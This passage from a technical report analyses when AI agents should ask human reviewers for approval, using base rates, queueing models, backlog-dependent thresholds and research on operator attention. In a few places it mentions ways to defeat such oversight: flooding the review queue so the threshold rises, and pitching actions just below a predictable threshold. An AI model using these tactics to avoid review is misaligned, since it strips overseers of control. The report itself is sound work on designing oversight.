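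Those 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, with 1,101 coming from a single attack in November 2021. The attacker got into a database through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the attacker began using the machine to scan others. The alerts continued for about three and a half hours, until an analyst cut the machine off. If software had grouped the alerts by machine, the analysts would have had one case to judge instead of more than a thousand. Without that attack, the share of true alerts would have been about one in a million.

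The figure also depends on what counts as a true alert. Yang and colleagues attribute 27% of the alerts to real attackers who failed to get in, so counting attempted break-ins as true alerts raises the share from 0.01% to 27%. Another 49% were *benign triggers*, alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own security scans. Yang and colleagues could not explain the remaining 24%, which may include attacks that nobody noticed. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers.

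An operator of AI agents has to define an incident before measuring the base rate. In this report, a harmful action that a reviewer stopped counts as an incident, but a risky command that happened to be harmless does not. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock argue that many real cases fall between clear incidents and clear non-incidents. Under the US rules they describe, two aircraft are in conflict when they come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but in busy airspace a controller may treat a separation of eight miles as urgent.

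The 0.01% should not be used as a base rate for agents. It is a share of alerts, not of all events, so it depends on the centre's alert rules as well as the number of attackers. It also differs from the precision that analysts experienced, because an automatic system handled 45% of the alerts without involving a person. Yang and colleagues warn that their data come from a single centre with an unusually open network. The monitor raised no relevant alert in 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

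### Estimating the base rate from few incidents

Setting an evidence threshold requires a value for p, but rare incidents provide little data for estimating it. The table below shows the 95% confidence interval for the base rate after an operator has checked 1,000 independent actions, and what each end of the interval implies in the running example.

| Incidents found in 1,000 actions | 95% interval for the base rate | Best evidence threshold | Incidents escalated at that threshold |
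|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.37% | 2.7 or more | 69% or fewer |
| 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% | 1.8 to 400 | 76% to 2% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.5 to 2.1 | 90% to 74% |

For zero incidents in 1,000 actions, the 3/n rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 0.3% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. After one incident in 1,000 actions, the data are compatible both with a system that escalates three-quarters of incidents and with one that escalates almost none. Ten incidents narrow the range of plausible escalation rates a great deal.

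When an operator is unsure of the base rate, the best threshold depends only on the average of the rates they consider possible, weighted by how likely each is. This is because the expected daily loss at any fixed threshold rises linearly with the base rate. If 0.1% and 1% seem equally likely, the average is 0.55%, which gives an evidence threshold of 1.8. That is much closer to the threshold for 1% than to the threshold for 0.1%, because a mistake does more harm on days when there are more incidents to miss.

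The average base rate can be calculated even when the operator has found no incidents. If every base rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the average after k incidents in n actions is (k + 1) / (n + 2). That is about 0.1% after no incidents in 1,000 actions and 0.2% after one. The corresponding evidence thresholds are about 10 and 5. With so little data, the starting assumption matters a lot; another common choice gives 0.05% after no incidents, which doubles the threshold to 20. Finding no incidents never justifies a base rate of zero, because then no evidence would be strong enough for the system to ask for review.

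The base rate can also differ between kinds of action. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily actions are routine, with a base rate of 0.1%, and the other 100 change live systems, with a base rate of 9.1%. There are still ten incidents a day, and the risk signal works as before. With a separate evidence threshold for each group, the system sends 74 requests a day instead of 165 and escalates 93% of incidents instead of 84%. The daily loss falls from 324 units to 139. But each further division leaves fewer incidents per group for estimating the base rate, so an operator with ten known incidents cannot usefully divide them among thirty kinds of action.

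### When the base rate changes suddenly

A new version of an agent, a new set of permissions or an attacker's campaign can suddenly change the base rate. Missing a rise can do much more harm than missing a fall. In the running example, if the rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the cut-off stays where it was, the operator loses about 103 units a day compared with the best cut-off. If the rate rises from 1% to 10%, the loss is about 1,055 units a day. An operator who has reason to suspect a rise will therefore usually lose less by lowering the evidence threshold at once and raising it again later than by waiting for proof.

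When incidents are rare, a change in their rate is hard to detect by counting them. If they average one a day, two or more will occur on about a quarter of days by chance. Alert counts can also mislead. Alerts at the Illinois centre peaked in early 2022, after the discovery of a serious flaw in the logging software Log4j, but much of that apparent wave of attacks was testing the centre had arranged. Outside testers engaged to probe its defences triggered 2.7 million alerts over the whole period, 92% of them about Log4j. Counting the incidents that reviewers confirm is better, but it leaves out those the system never escalated.

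Some teams rank alerts so that they don't have to estimate the base rate. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026), software orders security alerts by risk, and analysts work down the list until they run out of time. A change in the base rate raises or lowers every alert's probability of being true but leaves the order the same. Across eight sets of alerts, the best general method ranked a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by the severity level of the rule that raised the alert.

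The risk signal in the running example also ranks pairs correctly 92% of the time, yet its precision at the best threshold is 5% or 3%, depending on the base rate. So a good ranking does not determine how far down the list to review. With a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who worked until the end of the day would review 96 actions, when only 16 were worth a review. Reviewing the other 80 is reasonable only if the reviewer has no better use for the time.

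### Does low precision mean that the threshold is wrong?

A system isn't necessarily asking too often if 97% of its requests are pointless, though a manager may well conclude that it is. Precision is the average risk of the escalated actions, while the threshold is the lowest risk among them. A correct threshold of 1% can therefore produce a precision of 3% if most escalated actions are only slightly above the threshold.

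The right precision can be far lower when losses are severe. Suppose each incident would destroy a production database worth 10,000 units and the base rate is 0.1%. The best cut-off then produces 561 requests a day, and about one request in 570 concerns a real incident, a precision of 0.18%. Reviews and expected losses total 718 units a day, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything and 10,000 for reviewing nothing.

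High precision can also be a bad sign. The imaginary day in the first section had a precision of 18%, more than three times that of the best cut-off for the same base rate. But the system missed half of the incidents, so the total loss was about 528 units, compared with 324 at the best cut-off.

If precision falls below c / (h × L), the reviews together cost more than they save, and the cut-off is too low. The operator in the running example could tell from this that the old cut-off no longer fits, because precision is 0.5% and the threshold is 1%. If precision were above 1%, the cut-off could be too high, too low or right.

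*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for security teams: acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Better evidence eases this dilemma because it can raise both the share of incidents escalated and the precision, which moving the cut-off cannot do. In the running example, at a base rate of 0.1%, raising the sensitivity from 2 to 3 would increase the share of incidents escalated from 44% to 77% and the precision from 3% to 6%, and would halve the daily cost. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for analysing false positives as deeply as true ones. When a system escalates rare incidents, false positives also make up most of the data available to learn from.

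The manager's objection is stronger when it concerns the reviewer. Axelsson thought a security officer would find it hard to tolerate even 50% false alarms, and he expected that if fewer alarms were real, the officer would learn to ignore them all. He based this on studies of power stations and other plants, since nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. If he is right, or if people miss targets that they rarely see, low precision reduces the catch rate h. The escalation threshold depends on h, so it then rises after all.

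## How does a queue of waiting reviews raise the threshold?

At a threshold of 1%, the system in the running example sends 165 requests a day to a reviewer who can answer 96, so about 69 are left over each day. After a five-day week, nearly 350 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than three and a half working days for an answer.

### How long a request waits

Cutting the requests to exactly 96 a day would not be enough, because they arrive unevenly and the reviewer cannot use a quiet hour to answer requests that have not come in yet. The simplest model of this is the single-server queue. It has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random and independently of each other, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The average wait before a review starts is

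average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average review time,

where ρ is the utilisation. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the average number of requests that a new one finds ahead of it, including the one under review.

With 77 requests a day, utilisation is 80%. A new request has four others ahead of it on average and waits about 20 minutes. With 90 a day, utilisation is 94%, and a new request has 15 ahead of it and waits about 75 minutes. So 17% more requests nearly quadruple the wait. As utilisation approaches 100%, the average wait grows without limit. These figures assume that unanswered requests carry over to the next day. Waits would be shorter if the reviewer began each morning with an empty queue.

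Real review times may be more or less variable than the exponential distribution. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to people checking the work of AI systems, covers any distribution:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time.

Here v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every review takes the same time and 1 if review times follow an exponential distribution. At 80% utilisation, requests wait an average of 10 minutes if the reviewer spends exactly five minutes on each. If instead nine requests in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, the average review time is still five minutes, but v is 3.2 and the average wait rises to 42 minutes. An operator who measures only the average review time could be wrong about the wait by a factor of four.

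Bursts of requests have a similar effect. Kingman's approximation replaces the 1 in the formula with a measure of how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, which equals 1 for random arrivals. If that measure were 4, the 20-minute wait would become about 50 minutes. An agent that misreads one instruction and then asks separately about ten deletions creates such a burst, which is another reason to send the whole plan as a single request.

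### The price of attention

Suppose the operator keeps utilisation at 80%, which allows 77 requests a day. The system should request review of the 77 riskiest actions, so the signal cut-off has to rise from 1 to 1.47. An action with a signal of 1.47 has a 2.5% probability of being an incident, so 2.5% becomes the new escalation threshold.

Reviewing an action at the threshold prevents an expected loss of 2.5 units and costs 1 unit. The least valuable review that the reviewer still does is therefore worth about 1.5 units after paying for itself. Any additional request would have to displace a review worth at least that much. This is the price of attention, and if we call it a, the rule becomes: ask when

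q × h × L ≥ c + a, which is the same as q ≥ (c + a) / (h × L).

The table shows the threshold and the implied price for several levels of utilisation. The last column leaves out the cost of waiting.

| Requests a day | Utilisation | Average wait | Threshold | Implied price | Incidents escalated | Reviews and missed incidents, units a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 50% | 5 minutes | 4.1% | 3.1 | 61% | 439 |
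| 77 | 80% | 20 minutes | 2.5% | 1.5 | 70% | 376 |
| 90 | 94% | 75 minutes | 2.1% | 1.1 | 73% | 358 |
| 165 | 172% | grows without limit | 1% | 0 | 84% | 324, if someone could do the reviews |

The choice of 80% utilisation has to be justified by the loss that waiting causes. At that level, one more request waits 20 minutes itself and adds 100 minutes, on average, to the combined waiting time of other requests. If an hour of waiting counts as a loss of about 0.75 units, those two hours count as 1.5 units, and 80% is the best level. At 90 requests a day, one more request would add more than 21 hours of waiting. Moving from 77 requests a day to 90 reduces the combined loss from reviewing and from missed incidents by less than 20 units a day, but it raises total waiting time from about 26 hours to about 113. That is worthwhile only if an hour of waiting counts as less than about 0.2 units, which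 might be true for an agent that can do other work in the meantime.

When the reviewer's time is the limit, some of the earlier corrections no longer move the threshold. A catch rate of 80% doesn't change which 77 actions are riskiest, so the threshold stays at 2.5% and the implied price of attention falls to about 1 unit. The direct cost of a review may also matter less than it seems. If the reviewer is on a salary and has no other duties, one more review adds nothing to wages but still takes five minutes, and the implied price rises to make up for the missing wage cost. By contrast, when the base rate is 0.1%, the best threshold produces only 16 requests a day, so the queue is nearly always empty and the implied price is close to zero.

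### Why agents that share a reviewer ask too often

Suppose ten agents share one reviewer and each decides for itself when to ask. An agent that considers only its own action and wait will ignore the delay its request causes the other nine. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) analysed the same problem for customers at a service counter.

Every customer receives the same reward when served and loses money for each minute in the queue. New arrivals see how long the queue is and decide whether to join.

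When the reward is ten times the cost of waiting through one service, and customers arrive as fast as the server can work, self-interested customers join whenever fewer than ten people are in the system. The total benefit is greatest if they join only when there are fewer than four. Naor showed that a toll can lower the first limit to the second. Here the right toll is between 50% and 60% of the reward, and a limit on the length of the queue would work equally well. He also noticed that the selfish limit does not depend on how often customers arrive, which suggested that it could not be best for all of them. The threshold c / (h × L) has the same defect, since it is 1% whether the reviewer is idle or a week behind.

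*On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* extends the result to other arrival patterns. Naor warned, though, that a toll collector who wants to maximise revenue will charge too much. A review team that bills other departments for its time could also charge too much, and the agents would then ask for review too rarely.

A toll per request also doesn't discourage requests that take a long time to review. *Regulation of a single-server queue with customers who dynamically choose their service* (Jacobovic, 2020) derives a price for customers who decide during the service how long it should last. In the running example, a review costs 2.5 units including the price of attention, or half a unit per minute. A plan that takes 20 minutes to read should therefore cost at least 10 units, and the system should send it only if the review is expected to prevent that much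 loss.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

So far the threshold has been based on the average harm a request does by adding to waiting time, across busy and quiet periods. That harm is smaller when the reviewer is idle than when ten other requests are waiting, so the threshold should depend on the backlog. Suppose later requests keep arriving at the rate that gives 80% utilisation. A request that finds n others ahead of it then adds 20 + 25n minutes of waiting in total. If each hour of waiting does three-quarters of a unit of harm, the threshold is as follows.

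| Requests already with the reviewer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 7.5% |

When the queue is empty, the system would send requests at a rate of about 139 a day, more than the reviewer can answer, so a backlog would build. The rate would drop to about 45 a day with ten requests waiting, and the backlog would shrink.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out the best moving threshold when the AI system's reliability also changes. Tasks arrive at random, each with a risk score s, and the controller either lets the AI handle a task or sends it to a team of reviewers. The state of the system consists of the number of tasks with the reviewers, n, and the AI's current level of reliability, k. Reliability changes at random times, for example when the AI begins to receive data unlike its training data. When the AI is less reliable, the same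 score means a higher expected loss.

Let V(n, k) be the total expected future cost from a given state, with later costs discounted at a rate α. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Rearranged, Wang and Rachev's version is

α V(n, k) = w(n) + λ E[min{A(s, k), c + V(n+1, k) − V(n, k)}] + μ(n) [V(n−1, k) − V(n, k)] + Σ r(k, j) [V(n, j) − V(n, k)].

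The first term, w(n), is the cost per hour of having n tasks in the queue. The second covers new tasks, which arrive at rate λ. The controller takes the cheaper option for each: the expected loss A(s, k) if the AI acts alone, or the review cost c plus the increase in future cost from a longer queue. The third term covers reviews, which finish at rate μ(n), and the last covers changes in reliability, where r(k, j) is the rate of switching from level k to level j. The controller should therefore escalate when

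A(s, k) ≥ c + [V(n+1, k) − V(n, k)].

This is the rule from the running example, with the value of reviewers' attention in square brackets. That value now depends on the backlog and on the AI's reliability.

Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold never falls as the backlog grows. The proof requires V to be convex in n, meaning that each additional task in the queue adds at least as much cost as the one before. Their argument for this is loose. They say that the controller picks the lower of two convex functions and that the result inherits convexity, but the lower of two convex curves can have a peak where they cross. They also cite an earlier lemma. The conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a short calculation repairs the step. Write D(n) for V(n+1, k) − V(n, k). When a task arrives, the extra cost of having had one more in the queue is

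max{D(n) − A, −c} + min{A, c + D(n+1)}.

If D rises with n, neither part can fall, so convexity survives the controller's choice.

### When the AI becomes less reliable

The second result is that the threshold falls when reliability gets worse. Each unreviewed task is then more dangerous, which is a reason to escalate more. But the controller also predicts that more tasks will need review soon, which makes reviewers' attention more valuable and is a reason to escalate less.

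To ensure that the first effect outweighs the second, Wang and Rachev compare how much expected loss and the value of reviewers' attention increase when the system moves from the reliable to the unreliable state. They assume that the smallest increase in expected loss, over all risk scores, is at least as large as the largest increase in the value of attention, over all backlogs. That value is derived from V, so checking the assumption requires first solving the problem that the theorem is about. The assumption also looks too strong for their own simulation, where the expected loss at risk score s is 50s² in the reliable state and 100s² in the unreliable one. The increase is therefore zero at a score of zero, and the assumption holds only if unreliability never raises the value of attention at any backlog. But only the increase in loss near the threshold matters, and the threshold is far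 from zero. It does fall in their simulation, which suggests that the result is true more widely than the proof shows.

The threshold that falls is the one on the risk score. Suppose the AI's errors become twice as likely at every score. The correctly updated probability of error also doubles, so more actions exceed the same probability threshold. If reviewers' attention also becomes scarcer, the threshold on the true probability rises even though the cut-off on the score falls. The same distinction separated the escalation threshold from the evidence threshold when the base rate changed.

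### The capacity limit

Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a serious shortage of reviewers. Wang and Rachev suppose that an organisation limits the expected loss from unreviewed tasks. That limit determines the highest threshold allowed at each level of reliability, and so the smallest number of tasks that people must review. If the long-run average of these required reviews is below the team's capacity, some policy can meet the limit and keep the queue stable. If the average is above capacity, every policy either exceeds the loss limit or lets the queue grow for ever.

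In the running example, the riskiest 96 actions a day are those with a risk of about 2% or more, and they include 74% of the incidents. With one reviewer, at least about 2.6 incidents a day will therefore be missed on average, whichever actions the system sends for review. An operator who wants every action with a risk above 1% reviewed needs a second reviewer or a less active agent.

The theorem concerns long-run averages, so compulsory work can exceed capacity for a while if the team catches up later. Wang and Rachev describe the queue as a store of spare capacity for such periods. But waits can still be very long even when the average queue is finite. Wang and Rachev also assume perfect reviewers who work at a constant speed, whereas real operators' speed can depend on their workload.

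*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a cap on reviewing hours protects reviewers from overload but does not limit the backlog, so something must also regulate how many cases enter the queue. It also notes that if demand for review keeps growing at a steady rate while capacity stays the same, the share of cases people review must shrink towards zero. Suppose the agent in the running example took 10,000 actions a day, still with a base rate of 1%. To keep one reviewer at 80% utilisation, the threshold would have to be about 19%, and the system would escalate only 28% of incidents.

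### How much does a moving threshold save?

Wang and Rachev simulated a content-moderation service for 10,000 minutes. Ten tasks arrived each minute, and five reviewers could each handle 1.2 a minute. Wang and Rachev give the reviewers' combined capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five times 1.2 is 6. Either way, the team could not review everything. The AI became unreliable every 20 minutes on average and stayed that way for about five minutes. Each review added a penalty of 2 units, and each task in the queue added half a unit per minute.

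| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to backlog only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The main result, a 55% saving over the fixed threshold, rests on an unfair comparison. Under the fixed policy, the reviewers had an average of 0.22 tasks with them, which means they received only about one in 40 arriving tasks, or one every four minutes. Yet Wang and Rachev report that they chose the fixed threshold to minimise cost. With their stated parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.27 would send about 4.9 tasks a minute to review. The expected cost per minute would be about 9.2 units for errors, 9.7 for reviews and 3.3 for waiting. The total of roughly 22 units is less than the reported cost of the supposedly optimal policy.

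The simulation therefore does not show that a moving threshold is much better than a well-chosen fixed one. The other two policies differ by only 3.5% in cost, although responding to reliability nearly halved the rate of severe errors. An operator would do well to find a good fixed threshold first and then test whether moving it helps.

Queueing researchers also studied thresholds that rise with the queue decades ago. Miller (1969), in *A Queueing Reward System with Several Customer Classes*, asked which customers to accept when some are worth more than others, and showed that the best rule turns away the less valuable ones as the system fills up. According to Wang and Rachev, Stidham extended such results to networks of queues in 1985. *Optimal Dynamic Pricing Policies for an M/M/s Queue* proves the equivalent result for prices, which is that the best price never falls as the number of customers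 in the system rises.

Lewis, Ayhan and Foley (2002) studied a gatekeeper whose arrival rates, service rates and capacity change over time in a known way. They found conditions under which the best policy has a threshold that moves steadily in one direction, and a counterexample where those conditions fail. Wang and Rachev later said that this literature typically assumes conditions that do not change over time, and presented changing reliability as their contribution. Random changes in reliability are a real addition, but the 2002 counterexample is a reason not to assume that the threshold will move steadily in one direction.

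### Busy reviewers check less

The queue can also change what happens after the system has asked. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who chooses how long to spend on each piece of AI output. Checking for r hours multiplies the remaining probability of an error by e^(−κr), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. An error that escapes costs K, and an hour of the reviewer's time has a price, θ, which reflects the delay to everything else in the queue. The reviewer does best to check an output only if its risk is above

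θ / (κ × K),

and to spend longer on riskier ones. When the queue grows, θ rises. The reviewer then skips more outputs and spends less time on each of the others.

In their numerical example, risky outputs become more common while the arrival rate stays the same, and the reviewer's threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. For an output with a 50% risk of error, the best checking time falls from about 46 minutes to 13. The formulas also imply that the reviewer stops checking each output when its remaining risk falls to the threshold, so the chance that an error survives a check rises from about 11% to 33%.

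This reviewer hurries to make the best use of scarce time, not out of fatigue or carelessness. But if the system has already raised its threshold because of the queue, scrutiny falls twice. In the running example, a threshold of 2.5% reduces the share of incidents escalated from 84% to 70%. If hurried reviews then catch only 80% of those, the reviewer stops 56% of all incidents. Both reductions can be justified if the system's calculation accounts for the second. A system that assumes a fixed catch rate will overestimate the protection that review provides.

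Skipping reviews may also save less time than it appears to, because the same team may have to repair the resulting errors, as Bartolucci and Vivo point out. Suppose the reviewer in the running example must spend two hours cleaning up after each missed incident. Skipping the review of an action with a 2.5% risk saves five minutes now but adds three minutes of expected repairs later. If each repair took longer than 200 minutes, skipping the review would make the queue longer on average.

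All of this is theory, without data on how reviewers behave. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that their equations can have several solutions and that a busier queue does not always raise the threshold. They also warn that an attacker can aim just below a predictable threshold, so they suggest making some inspections random.

### Should a safety threshold depend on the backlog?

Many people will think it wrong to let a dangerous action escape review because the reviewer is busy. Deleting a production database does the same damage however long the queue is. A threshold that rises with the backlog also rewards a company for employing too few reviewers, and an attacker could exploit it by flooding the queue with suspicious but harmless requests and acting once the threshold has risen.

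*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, gives a formal version of the objection. Suppose a risky action brings a gain G with probability 1 − ε and breaks a rule, with penalty M, with probability ε. An agent that maximises its expected reward will take the action if ε is below G / (G + M). That limit is above zero for any finite M, so no finite penalty guarantees that the agent will obey. The argument is sound, but it applies to every rule based on expected loss, including the 1% threshold with an idle reviewer. It supports absolute rules for actions that software can recognise in advance, such as deleting a production database. It doesn't help with the many actions that merely look a little suspicious, since each has some chance of being an incident and nobody can review them all.

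With one reviewer, keeping the threshold at 1% creates a backlog of several days, and the standard slips because someone will eventually approve requests without reading them. Sending more cases to the same number of reviewers does not ensure that they catch more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that targeted escalation detected about 15% more true cases than blanket oversight at the same false-positive rate of 1%.

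A hard ceiling answers the objection, which is much stronger against a threshold that can rise without limit. Suppose the operator in the running example lets the threshold move with the backlog but never above 3%. The threshold reaches this ceiling once six requests are with the reviewer. From then on, the system sends at most about 66 requests a day, well within the reviewer's capacity, so the backlog cannot keep growing. An attacker who floods the queue gains little, because every action the system rates above 3% still needs review. With one reviewer, the capacity limit rules out a ceiling below 2%. *SARC* adds that the system must refuse an action if nobody answers the review request in time.

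The company can also respond to the queue by hiring, and the price of attention helps to show when this is worthwhile. With two reviewers at 80% utilisation, the threshold in the running example falls to 1.1% and the average wait to about nine minutes. The system misses 1.7 incidents a day instead of 3.0, which saves about 128 units a day. A second reviewer's working day costs 96 units, so the company should hire one. A third would not be worth the cost, because they would prevent only about 60 units of loss a day.

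The operator can also slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must add delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing the agents keeps the threshold from rising but reduces the amount of work they do. In the running example, keeping a 1% threshold with one reviewer at 80% utilisation would limit the agent to about 460 actions a day instead of 1,000.

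If an operator lets the threshold rise, the system should record every action it lets through that it would have escalated on a quiet day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a check becomes optional under pressure if exceptions to it leave no lasting record. The log would show how much risk the company accepted because its reviewers were busy, and whether any of those actions did harm.

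## What did research on people supervising machines find about attention?

The queueing formulas assume that a reviewer starts the next request as soon as they are free and always works at the same average speed. In the 1950s engineers began to study how people divide their attention among instruments, and later studied how one operator supervises several vehicles. Their work casts doubt on both assumptions. Operators sometimes fail to notice that a machine needs attention, and their speed may depend on how busy they have recently been.

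### How often must a person look?

A person watching several dials can look at only one at a time. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, described the operator as a single channel that switches between many sources of information, whereas most earlier research had treated the operator as controlling a machine continuously. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, calculated how much of that channel each dial takes up.

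They began with the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal goes through W cycles a second, then 2W evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct it. Each look also takes time, which in their formula is

K × log₂(A / E) + C.

A is the size of the signal's swings, E is the error the task allows, K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes. The logarithm reflects a finding that people react more slowly when more things could happen. In an early experiment Senders and colleagues cite, reactions took 187 milliseconds with one possible stimulus and 622 with ten.

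Suppose W is 0.1, so the operator has to look at the dial every five seconds. If A / E is 8, and K and C are both 0.1 seconds, each look lasts 0.4 seconds and the dial takes up 8% of the operator's time. Twelve such dials take up 96%, so the designer should not add a thirteenth.

In the experiment behind this theory, five participants watched six dials, and the number of looks rose linearly with W. But the participants only had to notice when a signal went past a limit, not reconstruct it, and Senders and colleagues explain that the simple theory fitted because every signal had the same power and limits. For this kind of watching, the best time for the next look depends on the last reading. As in the break-even rule for escalation, the operator should look again once the probability of a dangerous value exceeds a threshold, which depends on the burden of looking and the harm of missing such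 a value.

For a signal that follows a normal distribution, the next look is due when

ρ × Y + n × √(1 − ρ²) = limit,

where Y is the last reading, ρ is the correlation between that reading and the signal's present value, and n depends on the risk that the operator accepts (2.33 for a risk of 1%). The readings and the limit are in standard deviations from the signal's average. Suppose the limit is 2, and ρ decays exponentially, falling to 37% after an hour.

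| Last reading | Time until the next look |
|---|---|
| At the average | 40 minutes |
| Halfway to the limit | 8 minutes |
| Three-quarters of the way to the limit | Under 2 minutes |

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter point out in *Visual sampling processes revisited* that Senders did not record where each dial's pointer was when people looked at it. His data therefore cannot show whether people look sooner at a dial that is close to its limit.

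A person overseeing an agent that never asks for review has to solve this problem alone. Escalation shifts most of the monitoring to the system, but the person still has to check, unprompted, for dangers the system cannot detect.

### Instruments and tasks in a queue

When twelve dials together take up 96% of an operator's time, several will often need a look at the same moment, and all but one must wait. *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (Carbonell, 1966) models the instruments in a jet as a queue for the pilot's attention. In the model, the pilot judges the risk on each instrument by how likely its reading is to have passed a limit and how serious that would be, then looks at the instrument with the greatest risk. Meanwhile, the risk on every other instrument grows. A fuel gauge moves slowly, but the pilot still looks at it occasionally because an unexpected change could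 be disastrous.

Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968), in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation*, compared a simulation of the model with the eye movements of people flying missions in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator, and reported a good correlation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the modeller chooses a penalty for each instrument and so could fit the model to many patterns of looking. Still, the model already accounts for the risk that builds up on the other instruments while a person looks at one.

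Rouse (1977), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations*, added a second server to the queue. In his simulations, a person and a computer could both handle the same tasks, and he varied the number of tasks, their difference in speed, and how often each made mistakes. Walden and Rouse (1977), in *A queueing model of pilot decision making*, obtained the parameters of such a model for pilots from an experiment.

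Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, proposed that the computer take over decisions when the person's workload becomes excessive and give them back when it becomes acceptable. Raising the escalation threshold as the backlog grows has much the same effect, except that it selects cases by risk, so the most dangerous ones still reach the person.

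### How many machines can one person handle?

The roboticists Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall worked on a simpler measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can control effectively:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to bring it back up. If a coding agent works alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, its *fan-out*, the estimated number of such agents one person can supervise, is 55/5 + 1 = 12.

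Twelve agents would keep the person busy for exactly 60 minutes in every hour, but only if their requests never overlapped. If the agents' working times and the person's review times vary randomly around the same averages, each request waits about 11 minutes. The person is still idle 16% of the time, because the requests arrive unevenly.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

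fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With a wait of 11 minutes, the fan-out of the coding agents falls from 12 to about 4. But the wait depends on the number of agents, and with five agents it would be only about two minutes. The wait and the fan-out are consistent with each other at about seven agents, each waiting just under four minutes. So waiting times measured with one number of machines don't directly show how many a person could handle. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

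Their main addition was a kind of waiting that queueing theory leaves out, in which a drone needs help and its operator is free but unaware of the problem. They call this a loss of *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, carried out a simulated mission with four drones. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Each person used one of four displays, with three people per display. The first was a table of text and the second a graphical timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons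 unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

| Why a drone was waiting | Average time |
|---|---|
| The operator was working on its problem | 82 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 seconds |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 seconds |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, their estimates of how many drones one person could handle fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The estimate fell least for the display with the veto, which gave operators the least to do, but operators using it still lost track of drones that needed their attention.

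When users of the display with warnings and suggestions had nothing urgent to do, they unexpectedly became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to avoid predicted busy periods, and they lost track of the drones. In the busier session, this group had longer queues than the groups with the plain timeline or the veto. A dashboard that forecasts a reviewer's workload could use up the reviewer's attention in the same way.

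With only three people per display, the differences between displays are uncertain. The researchers also inferred a loss of awareness from inactivity, so they would have counted an operator who was thinking about a problem without touching the controls as unaware of it. Everyone supervised four drones, so the estimates for other numbers of drones are extrapolations. The broad result, that unnoticed problems caused more waiting than the queue did, is less uncertain because the gap is so large. The developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* also reported overlooking agents that had stalled. The 20-minute average wait in the running example excludes such delays because it assumes that a free reviewer always notices a request.

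### When the reviewer's speed depends on workload

In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, Savla and Frazzoli (2009) asked how to pace the work of someone whose speed depends on how busy they have been. They describe their model as only loosely inspired by human performance.

The reviewer's recent utilisation, x, is a running average between 0 (idle for a long time) and 1 (busy for a long time). It rises towards 1 at the rate (1 − x) / τ while the reviewer works and falls towards 0 at the rate x / τ during a pause. The constant τ sets how long past work affects x. A task takes time S(x), where x is measured when the task begins. Tasks are identical and arrive at regular intervals, and the controller chooses when to release each one to the reviewer.

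Suppose the controller always releases a task at the same value of x. The reviewer works for S(x), which pushes x up, then has to pause until x falls back to where it started. The whole cycle takes

τ × ln(1 + (e^(S(x)/τ) − 1) / x),

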